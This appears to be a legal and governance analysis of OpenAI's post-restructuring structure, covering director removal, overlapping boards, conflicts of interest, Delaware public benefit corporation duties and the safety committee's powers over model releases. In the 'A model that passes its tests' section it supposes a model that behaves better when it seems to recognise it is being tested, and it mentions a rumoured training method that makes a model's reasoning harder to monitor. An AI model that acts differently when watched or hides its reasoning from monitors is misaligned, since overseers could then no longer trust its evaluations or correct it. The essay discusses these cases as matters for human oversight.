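Only the Foundation appoints directors, and it can remove them. Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate that shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine.

If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against removal, the other shareholders must supply two-thirds of all votes to remove a director. They held 74% of the stock at the closing, so they would have needed about 90% of their votes. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that the Foundation's stake was 22.3% after the March 2026 funding round, which would lower that share to about 86%. If the stake is nearer 21%, as OpenAI's own valuation of it suggests, they would need about 84%.

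Blocking a director's removal takes more than a third of the votes, which the Foundation doesn't have by itself. At the closing, it and Microsoft together held about 53%, enough to block the removal of any director both wanted to keep. That is still true unless Microsoft has sold a large part of its stake.

All this assumes that the certificate requires two-thirds of all shares, not two-thirds of the votes cast. The assumption is reasonable because Delaware's default rule for removing directors counts all shares, but Not For Private Gain's account doesn't specify the method. If only votes cast count, holders of about 57% of the other shares could remove a director, provided that only the Foundation voted against. It is also unclear which shares can vote. Class B holders can presumably vote on removals, since the exceptions for Class B stock in paragraph 7 would be pointless if that stock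 had no vote on directors at all.

Even united, investors could not install a board of their own, because the Foundation names the replacements. The annual limit keeps them from dismissing one appointee after another until the Foundation chooses somebody they like, so their vote works mainly as a threat. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors would use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission, and directors who want to keep their seats do have some reason not to antagonise the owners of most of the stock.

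### Nine directors on both boards

When the new structure took effect, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says it shares directors to "avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, because a charity board that learned about the company second-hand would struggle to oversee it, and directors who know the business can notice trouble sooner.

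Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. That claim was too strong even then, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, although the dismissal did not last. In May 2026, Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and that nobody had objected.

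Under settled Delaware law, a director of two companies owes each of them undiminished loyalty. The state's Supreme Court held this in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), where two directors of a subsidiary also sat on the board of its parent, which wanted to buy out the other stockholders. The two directors used the subsidiary's information to work out for the parent that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. The subsidiary's other directors never saw the study, and its minority stockholders received $21 a share. The court also held that directors on both sides of a deal must prove it was entirely fair. It suggested that the case might have gone differently if independent directors had negotiated for the subsidiary.

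Nine people at OpenAI sit on both boards and have conflicting duties whenever the interests of the charity and the company differ. The California agreement settles one such conflict in advance. The company must provide the staff, technology and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two can't agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The agreement has no such rule for lobbying, for example, where directors may weigh profits when acting for the company but not when acting for the Foundation. The hardest case is the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors, because nine of the eleven people voting would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves or a fellow company director.

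Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, thought the overlap significantly undermined the power to hire and fire. Todor Markov, another former employee, was more hopeful because the attorneys general can enforce the directors' duty to the mission. Both views appear in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

The Foundation's special powers could protect the mission from investors, but Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the directors were really loyal to the company, the powers would mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The paper cites a Financial Times report from February 2025, when Musk was bidding for the nonprofit, that OpenAI was considering such powers, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover.

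OpenAI promised California two remedies. One is annual training for the directors who sit on both boards, covering what they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. It is a little odd for an employee of the company to teach the charity's directors when to overrule the company, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has a lawyer of its own. Training can prevent honest confusion about which duty applies, but it can't do much about a director who understands the duty and doesn't want to follow it.

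The other remedy was to appoint, within a year of the closing, a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026, about three months before the deadline, OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September it appointed Christiano to the Foundation's board and the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

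The appointment plainly satisfies the Delaware Department of Justice's announced condition that two Foundation directors stay off the company's board. California's slightly different wording requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair of the SSC to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means a director who was already serving in October 2025, OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the company's board. But the word could equally mean whoever is a director when the deadline arrives. Even *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile assessment of the first year, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move during an uproar over safety.

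The choice of Christiano deserves more weight than the timing of his appointment. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. A board that wanted a compliant director would be unlikely to have picked him, but he and Kolter hold only two of the eleven votes.

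### Directors' outside interests

Commercial ties, like sitting on both boards, could divide a director's loyalty. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain listed such ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten directors then serving. The table adds the stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras that *OpenAI Report Card* describes.

| Foundation director | Also on the company's board? | Commercial ties |
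|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Yes | Investments in Helion Energy, Retro Biosciences, Cerebras and others |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer; stake in Cerebras |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
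| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | No | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No | Joined after Not For Private Gain compiled its list |

The California agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides whether a relationship is that serious. OpenAI's website describes every listed director except Altman as independent, including Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi.

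If that approach extends to the new directors, eight of the company's nine directors are independent. A stricter test that excluded everyone with a listed commercial tie would leave only three, short of a majority. The position has worsened since the restructuring, when Obsolete judged that four of the company's eight directors plausibly failed the test. Larry Summers, one of the other four, has left, and both directors who joined in July run businesses that buy from OpenAI.

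Some of these ties are more serious than others. OpenAI is one supplier among many for a bank the size of BNY, and a customer has no obvious reason to want OpenAI to take risks for profit. Taylor's tie is more serious because Sierra builds its product with OpenAI's models. Stakes in suppliers are the most serious because a supplier's owners gain if OpenAI overpays, while the charity and the shareholders both lose.

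About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Brockman, all held equity. *OpenAI Report Card* also puts Altman's stake in Helion, a fusion company, at about $1.7 billion, and reports that OpenAI has been in talks to buy power from Helion. In total, Altman had more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Much of this became public through Musk's lawsuit. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

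*OpenAI Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing, but the stakes alone don't establish that. Under the corporate rules that *Oberly* applied to charities, an interested director's deal can stand if it was fair or if informed colleagues without a stake approved it, so it matters who approved each contract and what they knew. OpenAI responds that it has a conflict-of-interest policy, and it promised California that only independent directors would sit on the company's audit, pay and nominating committees. But as of September 2026 it had not published the details of the policy or the committees' membership, so its response is hard to check.

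Altman is reportedly taking no equity in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. This removes one motive for putting shareholders first. It also means his known financial interests are in companies that sell to OpenAI or hope to.

### The Foundation's interest in growth

Even a director with no outside interests would still be running a charity whose wealth is almost entirely company stock. OpenAI presents this as a strength in *Built to benefit everyone*, which says that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth and the more it can spend on philanthropy.

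Not For Private Gain argues that the warrant for extra shares gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would better serve the public, and that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releasing models.

The incentive is real, but it may have little to do with speed, because the warrant's value depends on the share price when it expires in 2040. Delaying a model by three months in 2026 would barely affect that price, unless OpenAI permanently lost its place among the leading developers as a result. The warrant gives the Foundation a stronger incentive to favour risk. It pays nothing if the share price rises ninefold, just short of the threshold, but could pay an enormous amount if the price rises thirtyfold, so it is worth more if the company gambles on an extreme outcome than if it grows steadily. The Foundation's ordinary stock gives it a more immediate interest in the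 company's growth.

The directors don't personally receive any of this money, which makes the temptation easier to resist. But they can also excuse giving in to it more easily, because a larger endowment can do more good. Charity law encourages them to consider the money, since *Oberly* requires them to protect the charity's assets. On safety and security issues, however, the SSC's members and the company's directors may not consider the financial interests of stockholders. The Foundation is a stockholder, so they must also disregard the value of its shares on those issues.

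## What must the company's directors weigh besides profit?

Except on questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group must balance the mission, the stockholders' returns and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. The directors can give up profit for the mission, or some of the mission for profit, and a court will rarely disturb their choice if they informed themselves first and had no personal stake in the outcome.

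### The statute, provision by provision

The rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, eight short sections of the state's corporation law. Ordinary corporate law applies to anything they don't cover.

Section 362 defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that intends to produce a public benefit and "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner". Its certificate must name at least one specific benefit, which can be a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on any group or interest other than the stockholders as stockholders. The statute sets no minimum size, so almost anything qualifies. OpenAI's mission easily qualifies, but it is so broad that it would be hard to prove that a particular decision went against it.

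Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people "materially affected" by the company's conduct, and the company's mission. Directors can't ignore any of the three, but the statute doesn't rank them or define who counts as "materially affected". At OpenAI that presumably includes users and employees, and perhaps people whose work the company's models replace. These groups' interests may conflict, and the directors have to weigh that too.

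Under section 365(b), directors do not have "any duty to any person" merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. For example, they must consider the interests of a teacher who relies on ChatGPT, but they have no legal duty to the teacher. They owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, whereas the Foundation's directors must serve the public.

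The same subsection protects directors from lawsuits over how they strike the balance, a protection lawyers call a safe harbor. The law treats directors as having met their fiduciary duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Section 365(c) gives directors more protection. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. Corporate certificates also commonly shield directors from damages for carelessness. If directors have no conflict, a court deciding whether that shield applies can't treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty. A PBC can opt out of this rule in its certificate, but the California agreement doesn't require OpenAI to do so. Where the shield applies, directors who fail to balance will normally owe no damages,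 although a court could still order the company to reverse the decision.

Section 366 requires the company to give stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. It doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider verify it, unless the certificate or bylaws require that.

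OpenAI has also promised the California Attorney General that it will issue fully public reports, at least once a year, that demonstrate progress toward its mission. The agreement doesn't list what the reports must contain. OpenAI must still produce the statutory statement, which must also cover the interests of people the company affects. The first statement is presumably due by October 2027.

In describing its structure, OpenAI writes that a PBC must "advance its stated mission and consider the broader interests of all stakeholders". This overstates the duty to the mission, which directors must balance against other interests and may sometimes sacrifice. OpenAI adds that the form ensures that the mission and commercial success "advance together". Nothing in the statute ensures this, and directors have to balance the two because they can conflict.

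### How far an ordinary board can go

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can be generous to workers, customers or the public, but only as a way to eventually make money for stockholders. This rule's limits came up in a dispute over craigslist, a classified-ads website that hardly tried to make money.

In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) described craigslist as a company of about 34 people that ran nearly all its ads free, charging only for job listings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned most of the stock, and eBay owned 28.4%. After eBay launched a competing site in 2007, the two men adopted a rights plan that restricted eBay from buying more shares and made its existing ones harder to sell. They argued that the plan protected craigslist's public-service culture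 from an owner who might want more revenue after they died.

Chandler, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, struck down the plan. He wrote that pursuing other interests "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". He admired the two directors' wish to serve communities, but held that a for-profit corporation with outside investors was not "an appropriate vehicle for purely philanthropic ends".

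The ruling was narrow. Chandler didn't order craigslist to charge for its ads, and the two men could go on running the site as before while they controlled it. He examined the rights plan closely because directors can use such plans to serve themselves. For everyday decisions, courts instead apply the business judgment rule and don't question directors' rational view that higher wages or a charitable gift will eventually benefit stockholders. Chandler also argued that the free ads made commercial sense because they drew the huge audience that landlords' brokers and employers paid to reach. "Giving away services to attract business is a sales tactic", he wrote.

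An ordinary board has a good deal of freedom in practice, as long as it can plausibly justify its decisions by long-run profit. Newmark and Buckmaster got into trouble because they openly rejected maximising stockholders' wealth and made no serious attempt to prove that craigslist's culture increased profit.

### The first ruling on the balancing duty

Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that no court gave direct guidance on the form until July 2026. The law firm Weil still calls case law on the directors' duties "scarce" in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, although nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs are publicly traded or plan to be.

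The ruling, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), came on 29 July and concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in the United States. In January 2025 MPower was about to fall below the $17 million in cash its loan terms required. Two of its lenders, which already owned 25.5% of its stock, offered emergency money in return for the right to convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares. Converting at $2.25 a share would raise their stake to almost 85%. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021.

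Three directors with no stake in the deal formed a committee, hired their own advisers and looked for alternatives. They approved the deal without a stockholder vote, although holders of more than half the stock had asked for one. Some of the other stockholders sued, mainly because they thought the committee should have searched harder for better terms.

Directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control of it must seek the best price for stockholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because pursuing price alone would contradict their duty to balance. If OpenAI Group received rival takeover bids, its directors could lawfully choose the lower one because they trusted that bidder more with the mission.

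Cook dismissed the stockholders' case before trial because of the safe harbor. He held that they had to allege facts showing that it didn't apply, and they had already conceded that the committee was disinterested and had not been grossly negligent. To decide whether any sensible person would have approved the deal, Cook applied the test for corporate waste, which is met only if the company got essentially nothing for what it gave. MPower got a loan of about $28 million.

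One part of the decision suggests that the balancing duty may not have much force. The committee won without having to show that it had thought about MPower's students, though it may well have done so. The stockholders eventually argued that nothing in the record showed that the committee had balanced anything. Cook answered that they had raised this too late and without supporting facts, and that they could have used their right to inspect the company's records before suing.

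Cook did not decide whether courts should look more closely when a PBC changes hands, by asking whether the directors' balancing was within a range of reasonableness. The plaintiffs were investors complaining about price, and they did not claim that directors had neglected the public benefit. The Court of Chancery is a trial court, so Delaware's Supreme Court could disagree.

### Ending free ChatGPT

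Suppose the company's staff estimate that ending free access to ChatGPT would add $3 billion a year to profits (an invented figure), even after subtracting the lost revenue from free users who would later have paid. Suppose too that the decision raises no safety or security issue. Free access plausibly serves the mission, because OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* includes the aim to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" and discusses making advanced AI abundant and affordable.

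The table compares the directors' position under ordinary corporate law, under the PBC statute and under the operating agreement that governed OpenAI's for-profit until October 2025.

| | Directors must | Directors may | Directors may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Seek long-run value for stockholders | End free access for profit alone, or keep it if they rationally expect it to pay off eventually | Keep it while conceding that it will always cost stockholders money |
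| PBC | Balance profit, the interests of people affected, and the mission | End free access or keep it, even at a lasting cost to profit | Consider only revenue, or disregard stockholders |
| Former operating agreement | Put the mission and the OpenAI Charter ahead of profit | Keep free access at a lasting loss, or end it if the money would do more for the mission | End it merely to raise investors' returns |

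The staff's estimate would make it hard for an ordinary board to keep free access. The board could dispute the figure, perhaps because rivals would gain the departing users and grow stronger. But if the directors accepted the estimate and kept free access out of kindness, they would be in much the same position as Newmark and Buckmaster.

A PBC's board wouldn't need a commercial excuse. It should find out how many people would lose access, how many of them could afford to pay, and whether a more limited free service would save most of the money. The law firm Akerman advises PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered all three interests. After taking these steps, the directors could vote either way and expect a court to leave the decision alone. A director whose own business stood to gain from the change should abstain, because the safe harbor covers only disinterested decisions.

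Even the former operating agreement didn't guarantee free access. A board could have ended it in good faith because the company needed $3 billion a year for computing power to build AGI. OpenAI made a similar argument for the whole restructuring.

A board that wanted to end free access could therefore probably do so under any of the three regimes, but the regimes differ in which reasons it could lawfully rely on. A PBC's directors can decide, after considering the users and the mission, that the gain to stockholders matters more, whereas under the former operating agreement a gain to investors could never outweigh the mission.

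### Real freedom, or discretion that nobody can check?

Corporate lawyers tend to present the PBC form as giving directors freedom. Simmerman and colleagues, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, expect boards that act rationally, on good information and without conflicts to have "significant protection and flexibility". Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* describes the safe harbor as a "statutory business judgment rule" and says directors are free of any singular duty to maximise stockholder value in other decisions as well as in sales of control.

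Section 365(a) supports this reading because it treats the public benefit as an end in itself, so directors don't have to show that pursuing it will be profitable. The statute assigns no weights to the interests directors must balance, so it will seldom force them to choose profit, and those who favour the mission get the same protection as those who don't. Not For Private Gain therefore now seems to have overstated the risk when it warned in May 2025 that even directors chosen by the nonprofit might conclude that their duty required them to favour profit, and that any replacements would face the same facts and might have to make the same choice. The Foundation can influence the balance by appointing people who care more about the mission.

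OpenAI's board may have less protection than most, however, because every director of the company also sits on the board of the Foundation, which appoints them. Cook noted that a director doesn't have a conflict merely because a stockholder nominated them, but also that the MPower stockholders hadn't alleged that the nominees held any position with the lender that chose them. If OpenAI's directors kept free access at a cost of $3 billion a year, investors could point to their Foundation seats and argue that they had been serving the Foundation and were not disinterested. The directors could reply that the Foundation's mission is also the company's stated benefit, so weighing it is part of their job. That reply seems sound to me only where the decision serves the mission, and it would be weaker if the decision also favoured the Foundation in some other way.

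 If investors won that argument, the directors would lose the safe harbor in exactly the cases where they had put the mission first.

Critics see discretion without accountability. Not For Private Gain called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice", since only significant shareholders can enforce it and no reported case showed that any had. *Director Primacy Is Taken to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* is the title of an August 2025 essay by David Yosifon on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. (Director primacy is the idea that directors, not stockholders, should have the final say.)

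The statute mostly supports the critics. People who benefit from the mission have no claim under the statute, and stockholders who sue must get past the safe harbor. The safe harbor can also protect outsiders. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) points out that nobody can be liable for helping directors breach a duty that the law deems them to have met. If the safe harbor covered OpenAI's directors, it would therefore also protect an investor who had pressed them to end free ChatGPT.

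Cook's opinion may also have made it harder to show that directors were uninformed. He wrote that under the closer form of review, plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting that directors failed to inform themselves about "the three interests" they have to balance. Sidley takes this to mean that plaintiffs must allege a failure on all three. Read literally, that requirement would protect a board that studied its revenue forecasts carefully but never asked about the mission, which would defeat the purpose of a duty to balance. A later court could require plaintiffs to address all three interests but let them win by showing that the board ignored one.

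Directors still face some checks. They lose the safe harbor if they have a conflict of interest or decide without informing themselves, and Sidley warns boards not to treat the ruling as permission to abandon careful process. The Foundation can also replace directors whose priorities it dislikes. But a court applying the safe harbor mainly examines how the directors reached a decision, and it will rarely find that they gave the mission too little weight.

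The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation (PBC) as a business that "must consider interests beyond shareholders". That is accurate, and outside safety and security, the company's directors owe society little more than this consideration. For example, before ending free ChatGPT, they would have to find out how the change would affect its users and the mission, but they wouldn't have to keep it free.

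## When must safety come before profit?

In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that directors of a public benefit corporation would have no primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI changed the default rule in the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI changed it only for safety and security issues. On those issues, the company's directors must consider the mission alone and ignore what a decision would cost stockholders.

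The safety-and-security clause works alongside the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The clause puts the mission first, which isn't quite the same as putting safety first, so a director who honestly believes that humanity would gain from a risky release may vote for it.

### The wording

The clause is in the second paragraph of Article III of the company's certificate, according to Not For Private Gain. It requires the company's board to "consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", according to paragraph 8 of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General. The board may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware's Statement of No Objection has almost the same text, but puts the duty on the company's "directors" instead of its "Board".

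The rule in the certificate binds the directors under corporate law, whether or not a state is monitoring them. In paragraph 8, OpenAI assures California that the certificate contains such a rule. If the certificate turned out to be narrower than paragraph 8, directors who followed the certificate would comply with corporate law, but OpenAI would have misinformed the state.

The words "any other interest" cover more than money. On a safety issue, the interests of employees, users and others the company affects no longer count separately. A hospital waiting for a new model, for example, counts only as part of the humanity that the mission is supposed to benefit.

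Investors can't remove the clause by themselves, because changes to Article III need the Foundation's approval. California is entitled to notice if the company's mission changes, but that right doesn't clearly cover the clause, since OpenAI could delete it without changing the mission's wording. OpenAI would still struggle to do this quietly, because the deletion would contradict paragraph 8 and the Delaware Department of Justice is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

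### How section 141(a) allows it

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the law or the corporation's certificate provides otherwise. A certificate can, for example, give some of the board's powers to someone else. OpenAI's clause makes a smaller change. The board still makes safety decisions, but the clause limits what directors may consider when making them. OpenAI had to put this limit in the certificate for it to last, because a later board could repeal an ordinary board resolution.

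An investor could still challenge the clause by arguing that a certificate can't forbid directors to consider something the public benefit corporation statute requires them to consider. That statute requires directors to balance stockholders' interests against other interests, and it overrides the rest of the corporation law where the two differ. OpenAI would presumably reply that section 141(a) lets a certificate change the board's role, and that investors bought their shares subject to the certificate. The question looks open, because the July 2026 ruling on the balancing duty didn't involve a clause like this one.

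Even if that challenge succeeded and a court struck down the clause, the SSC could probably still halt a model. Its members act for the Foundation, a charity with no stockholders whose interests must be weighed, and OpenAI has promised by contract to respect their authority. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a corporation to promise a stockholder that it won't take certain actions without approval.

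### What the committee can do

The nonprofit's board set out the SSC's powers in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, more than a year before the restructuring. Both states required the committee to stay with the Foundation. If it had moved to the company, its members would have acted as directors of a business, and only the clause would have protected them from the general duty to balance.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board, but that rule doesn't apply to the other members. In September 2024 they were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who all now sit on both boards. If Paul Christiano's appointment is the only change since then, three of the committee's five members also owe duties to the company.

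The committee's chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever information the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about AI safety and security. This prevents the board from withholding information from him, but it doesn't help much if the staff haven't told the board either. The committee would then have to rely on its general authority to review the company's safety practices, or on the Foundation's right of access to the company's research and employees.

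The company and the Foundation also had to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The right must match the practice before the restructuring, but the agreement doesn't describe that practice.

If this is a true approval right, the company can't release a model until the committee has acted, whereas a power to object would let the company go ahead whenever the committee does nothing. The word "effective" could mean either. In testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter mentioned a "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee normally looks at a model before its release.

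The SSC can also require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The main thresholds are in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. Under that policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model's capabilities have crossed a threshold in an area such as cyber operations, and whether the safeguards are good enough.

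OpenAI writes the thresholds and can change them. But the committee's power doesn't depend on the thresholds, so the company can't weaken that power by making them more lenient. The agreement also requires the Foundation to give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

### A model that passes its tests

Suppose a new model meets every safety threshold and the company wants to release it next week. Waiting six weeks would cost $400 million in revenue (an invented figure). One member of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has doubts because the model behaved better whenever it seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

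That member can ask for more evidence but probably can't stop the release alone. Delaware board committees normally act by majority vote, so on a committee of five, two other members would have to agree. The unpublished resolution could set a different rule.

The committee can halt systems that it finds dangerous or take time to resolve ambiguities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). It doesn't have to prove that a system is dangerous, and the California agreement sets no standard of proof.

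The members may consider how bad the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it and what six more weeks of testing might reveal. They may also consider that releasing the model now might speed up medical research, or that a delay might let a less careful rival get ahead, because both bear on whether AGI benefits humanity. They are not allowed to consider the $400 million as a loss to investors.

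A member might argue that OpenAI needs the $400 million for computing power and that the mission will suffer without it. The clause rules out considering stockholders' financial interests, but it less clearly rules out considering revenue as a means to the mission. OpenAI defended its whole restructuring with this kind of reasoning. At a company valued at more than $1 trillion, $400 million is too little to make the argument credible, but a year's delay to its most important model might be enough. Directors could then reintroduce much of the commercial case, as long as they sincerely tied it to the mission.

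If a majority of the committee votes to halt the release, the company must hold the model back. If the committee allows the release, the company's board can still delay it, and the clause applies to that decision too. The nine people who sit on both boards therefore can't consider investors' losses in either role. They could consider the whole $400 million if they were only setting the model's price.

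Not For Private Gain expresses hope that the attorneys general will require the committee to record its reasons when it makes important decisions, such as those about deployment. Without such a record, it would be very hard to prove that a member had considered a factor the clause forbids them to consider.

### What counts as a safety and security issue?

No public document defines the term. The September 2024 resolution and the contract that gives the SSC its approval right are the most likely to clarify it, but OpenAI had published neither when Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026. The campaign pointed out that OpenAI could easily settle the question by disclosing the relevant part of the contract. California's attorney general is better placed than the public to learn what the term means, because the agreement quotes the resolution and requires OpenAI to hand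 over the contract.

Under paragraph 8, safety and security issues include "all actions and decisions" that the SSC's members take in that role. So once the committee acts on a matter, the company's directors must treat it as a safety and security issue. This lets the committee settle some doubtful cases by taking them up, but only if they fall within its mandate and it hears about them.

The table gives a reading of the published terms. OpenAI has not confirmed any of it.

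| Decision | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model or holding it back | Yes | Both states' terms expressly include it |
| Testing, monitoring and securing unreleased models | Almost certainly | The SSC reviews safety and security in "model development and deployment" |
| Protecting teenagers who use ChatGPT | Probably | It is a safety issue in the ordinary sense, and the California agreement has a separate promise about it |
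| Selling models to the military | Unclear | It affects how people use the models, but it is also a commercial contract |
| Dismissing safety researchers | Unclear | It is a staffing decision that may weaken safety work |
| Lobbying on AI laws | Doubtful | It can affect safety, but neither state's terms mention it |
| Setting prices | Usually not | It would become a safety issue if a low price spread a dangerous capability |

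Not For Private Gain objected most explicitly to the omission of lobbying. If the company's directors had to decide whether to oppose a law requiring safety tests, they could argue that the decision concerned legislation, not the safety of any OpenAI model. On that reading, they could weigh the cost of the tests to investors. A critic would reply that the law would change how OpenAI tests its own models, which makes it a safety issue "related to the OpenAI enterprise". The critic's argument is stronger on those words alone, but the committee's narrower mandate over model development and deployment supports the directors.

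In September 2026, the campaign also asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC had reviewed its contract with the Pentagon.

Staffing decisions raise a similar problem. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies after the company fired them from its safety and alignment staff. They argued that the firing and OpenAI's handling of it bore directly on safety oversight, because safety staff need to be able to raise concerns and consult outside experts without fear. They called this "an essential safety mechanism".

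They have a point, but almost any decision at an AI company affects safety a little, including the size of the research budget. If an indirect effect were enough, the clause would apply to nearly everything, and the general duty to balance would govern very little. A court would probably want a closer connection. A policy that forbade staff to report dangerous test results would have one, but an ordinary dismissal for misconduct wouldn't, even if the employee worked on safety.

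Some technical choices are both commercial and safety decisions. For example, a training method might make a model cheaper to run but its reasoning harder for people to monitor. According to rumours cited in Not For Private Gain, OpenAI accepted this trade-off in its Astra model. Directors could consider the savings for stockholders only if they treated the method as an engineering choice rather than a safety issue.

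Such a choice may never reach the directors. Paragraph 8 restricts the company's board and the members of the SSC, but it doesn't mention the managers and engineers who make most safety decisions, such as how to test an unreleased model, how closely to supervise it and when to resume training after something goes wrong. The ban on considering profit applies to these staff only indirectly, through the instructions and policies that the directors approve. Not For Private Gain argues that the states secured commitments about precisely these decisions, which is true of the SSC's authority to review them.

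### The clause and the deleted word

Even The Week, whose headline was about the deletion of "safely", listed the committee and the clause among steps that might help keep people safe. The committee and the clause have far more legal force than the deleted word, which imposed no duty on directors. The clause gives directors an instruction and removes a common excuse for ignoring it, that they owed something to investors. It also helps a cautious board, because if stockholders complained that a delay had cost them money, the directors could reply that the certificate had forbidden them to consider that.

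Adding "safely" to the mission in the certificate would still have made the clause stronger, because the mission's wording determines what directors look for. As the states describe it, the clause gives primacy to the mission and leaves directors to decide how much risk the mission allows. That is weaker than what Delaware's attorney general announced, which was that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security".

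That judgment could be very difficult. Christiano estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Two directors could accept those figures, care only about humanity and still disagree about releasing a model. One might think the risk is plainly too high, while the other might think that a delay at OpenAI would leave the risk unchanged and let less careful developers take the lead.

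Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that a duty to something as broad as humanity can bind anyone. Latsonas contrasts this duty with the one in *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a 1928 New York case in which one business partner secretly took a valuable lease that he should have offered to share. The court could enforce a strict duty there because it knew who the other partner was and what he had lost. Humanity has no single interest that a court could check in that way. This is a good objection to the idea that the clause guarantees safe decisions. It has less force against the ban on considering stockholders' financial interests, which is specific enough for a court to apply if it has evidence of the directors' reasons.

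The more practical objection is that a few part-time directors can't supervise a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain called it "unrealistic" to expect them to do so alone and argued that the committee should have full-time staff and outside experts. *OpenAI Report Card* says more harshly that the committee "technically exists on paper". A vague clause can cover risks that nobody foresaw in 2025, but the committee can act on them only if somebody has the time and expertise to notice them.

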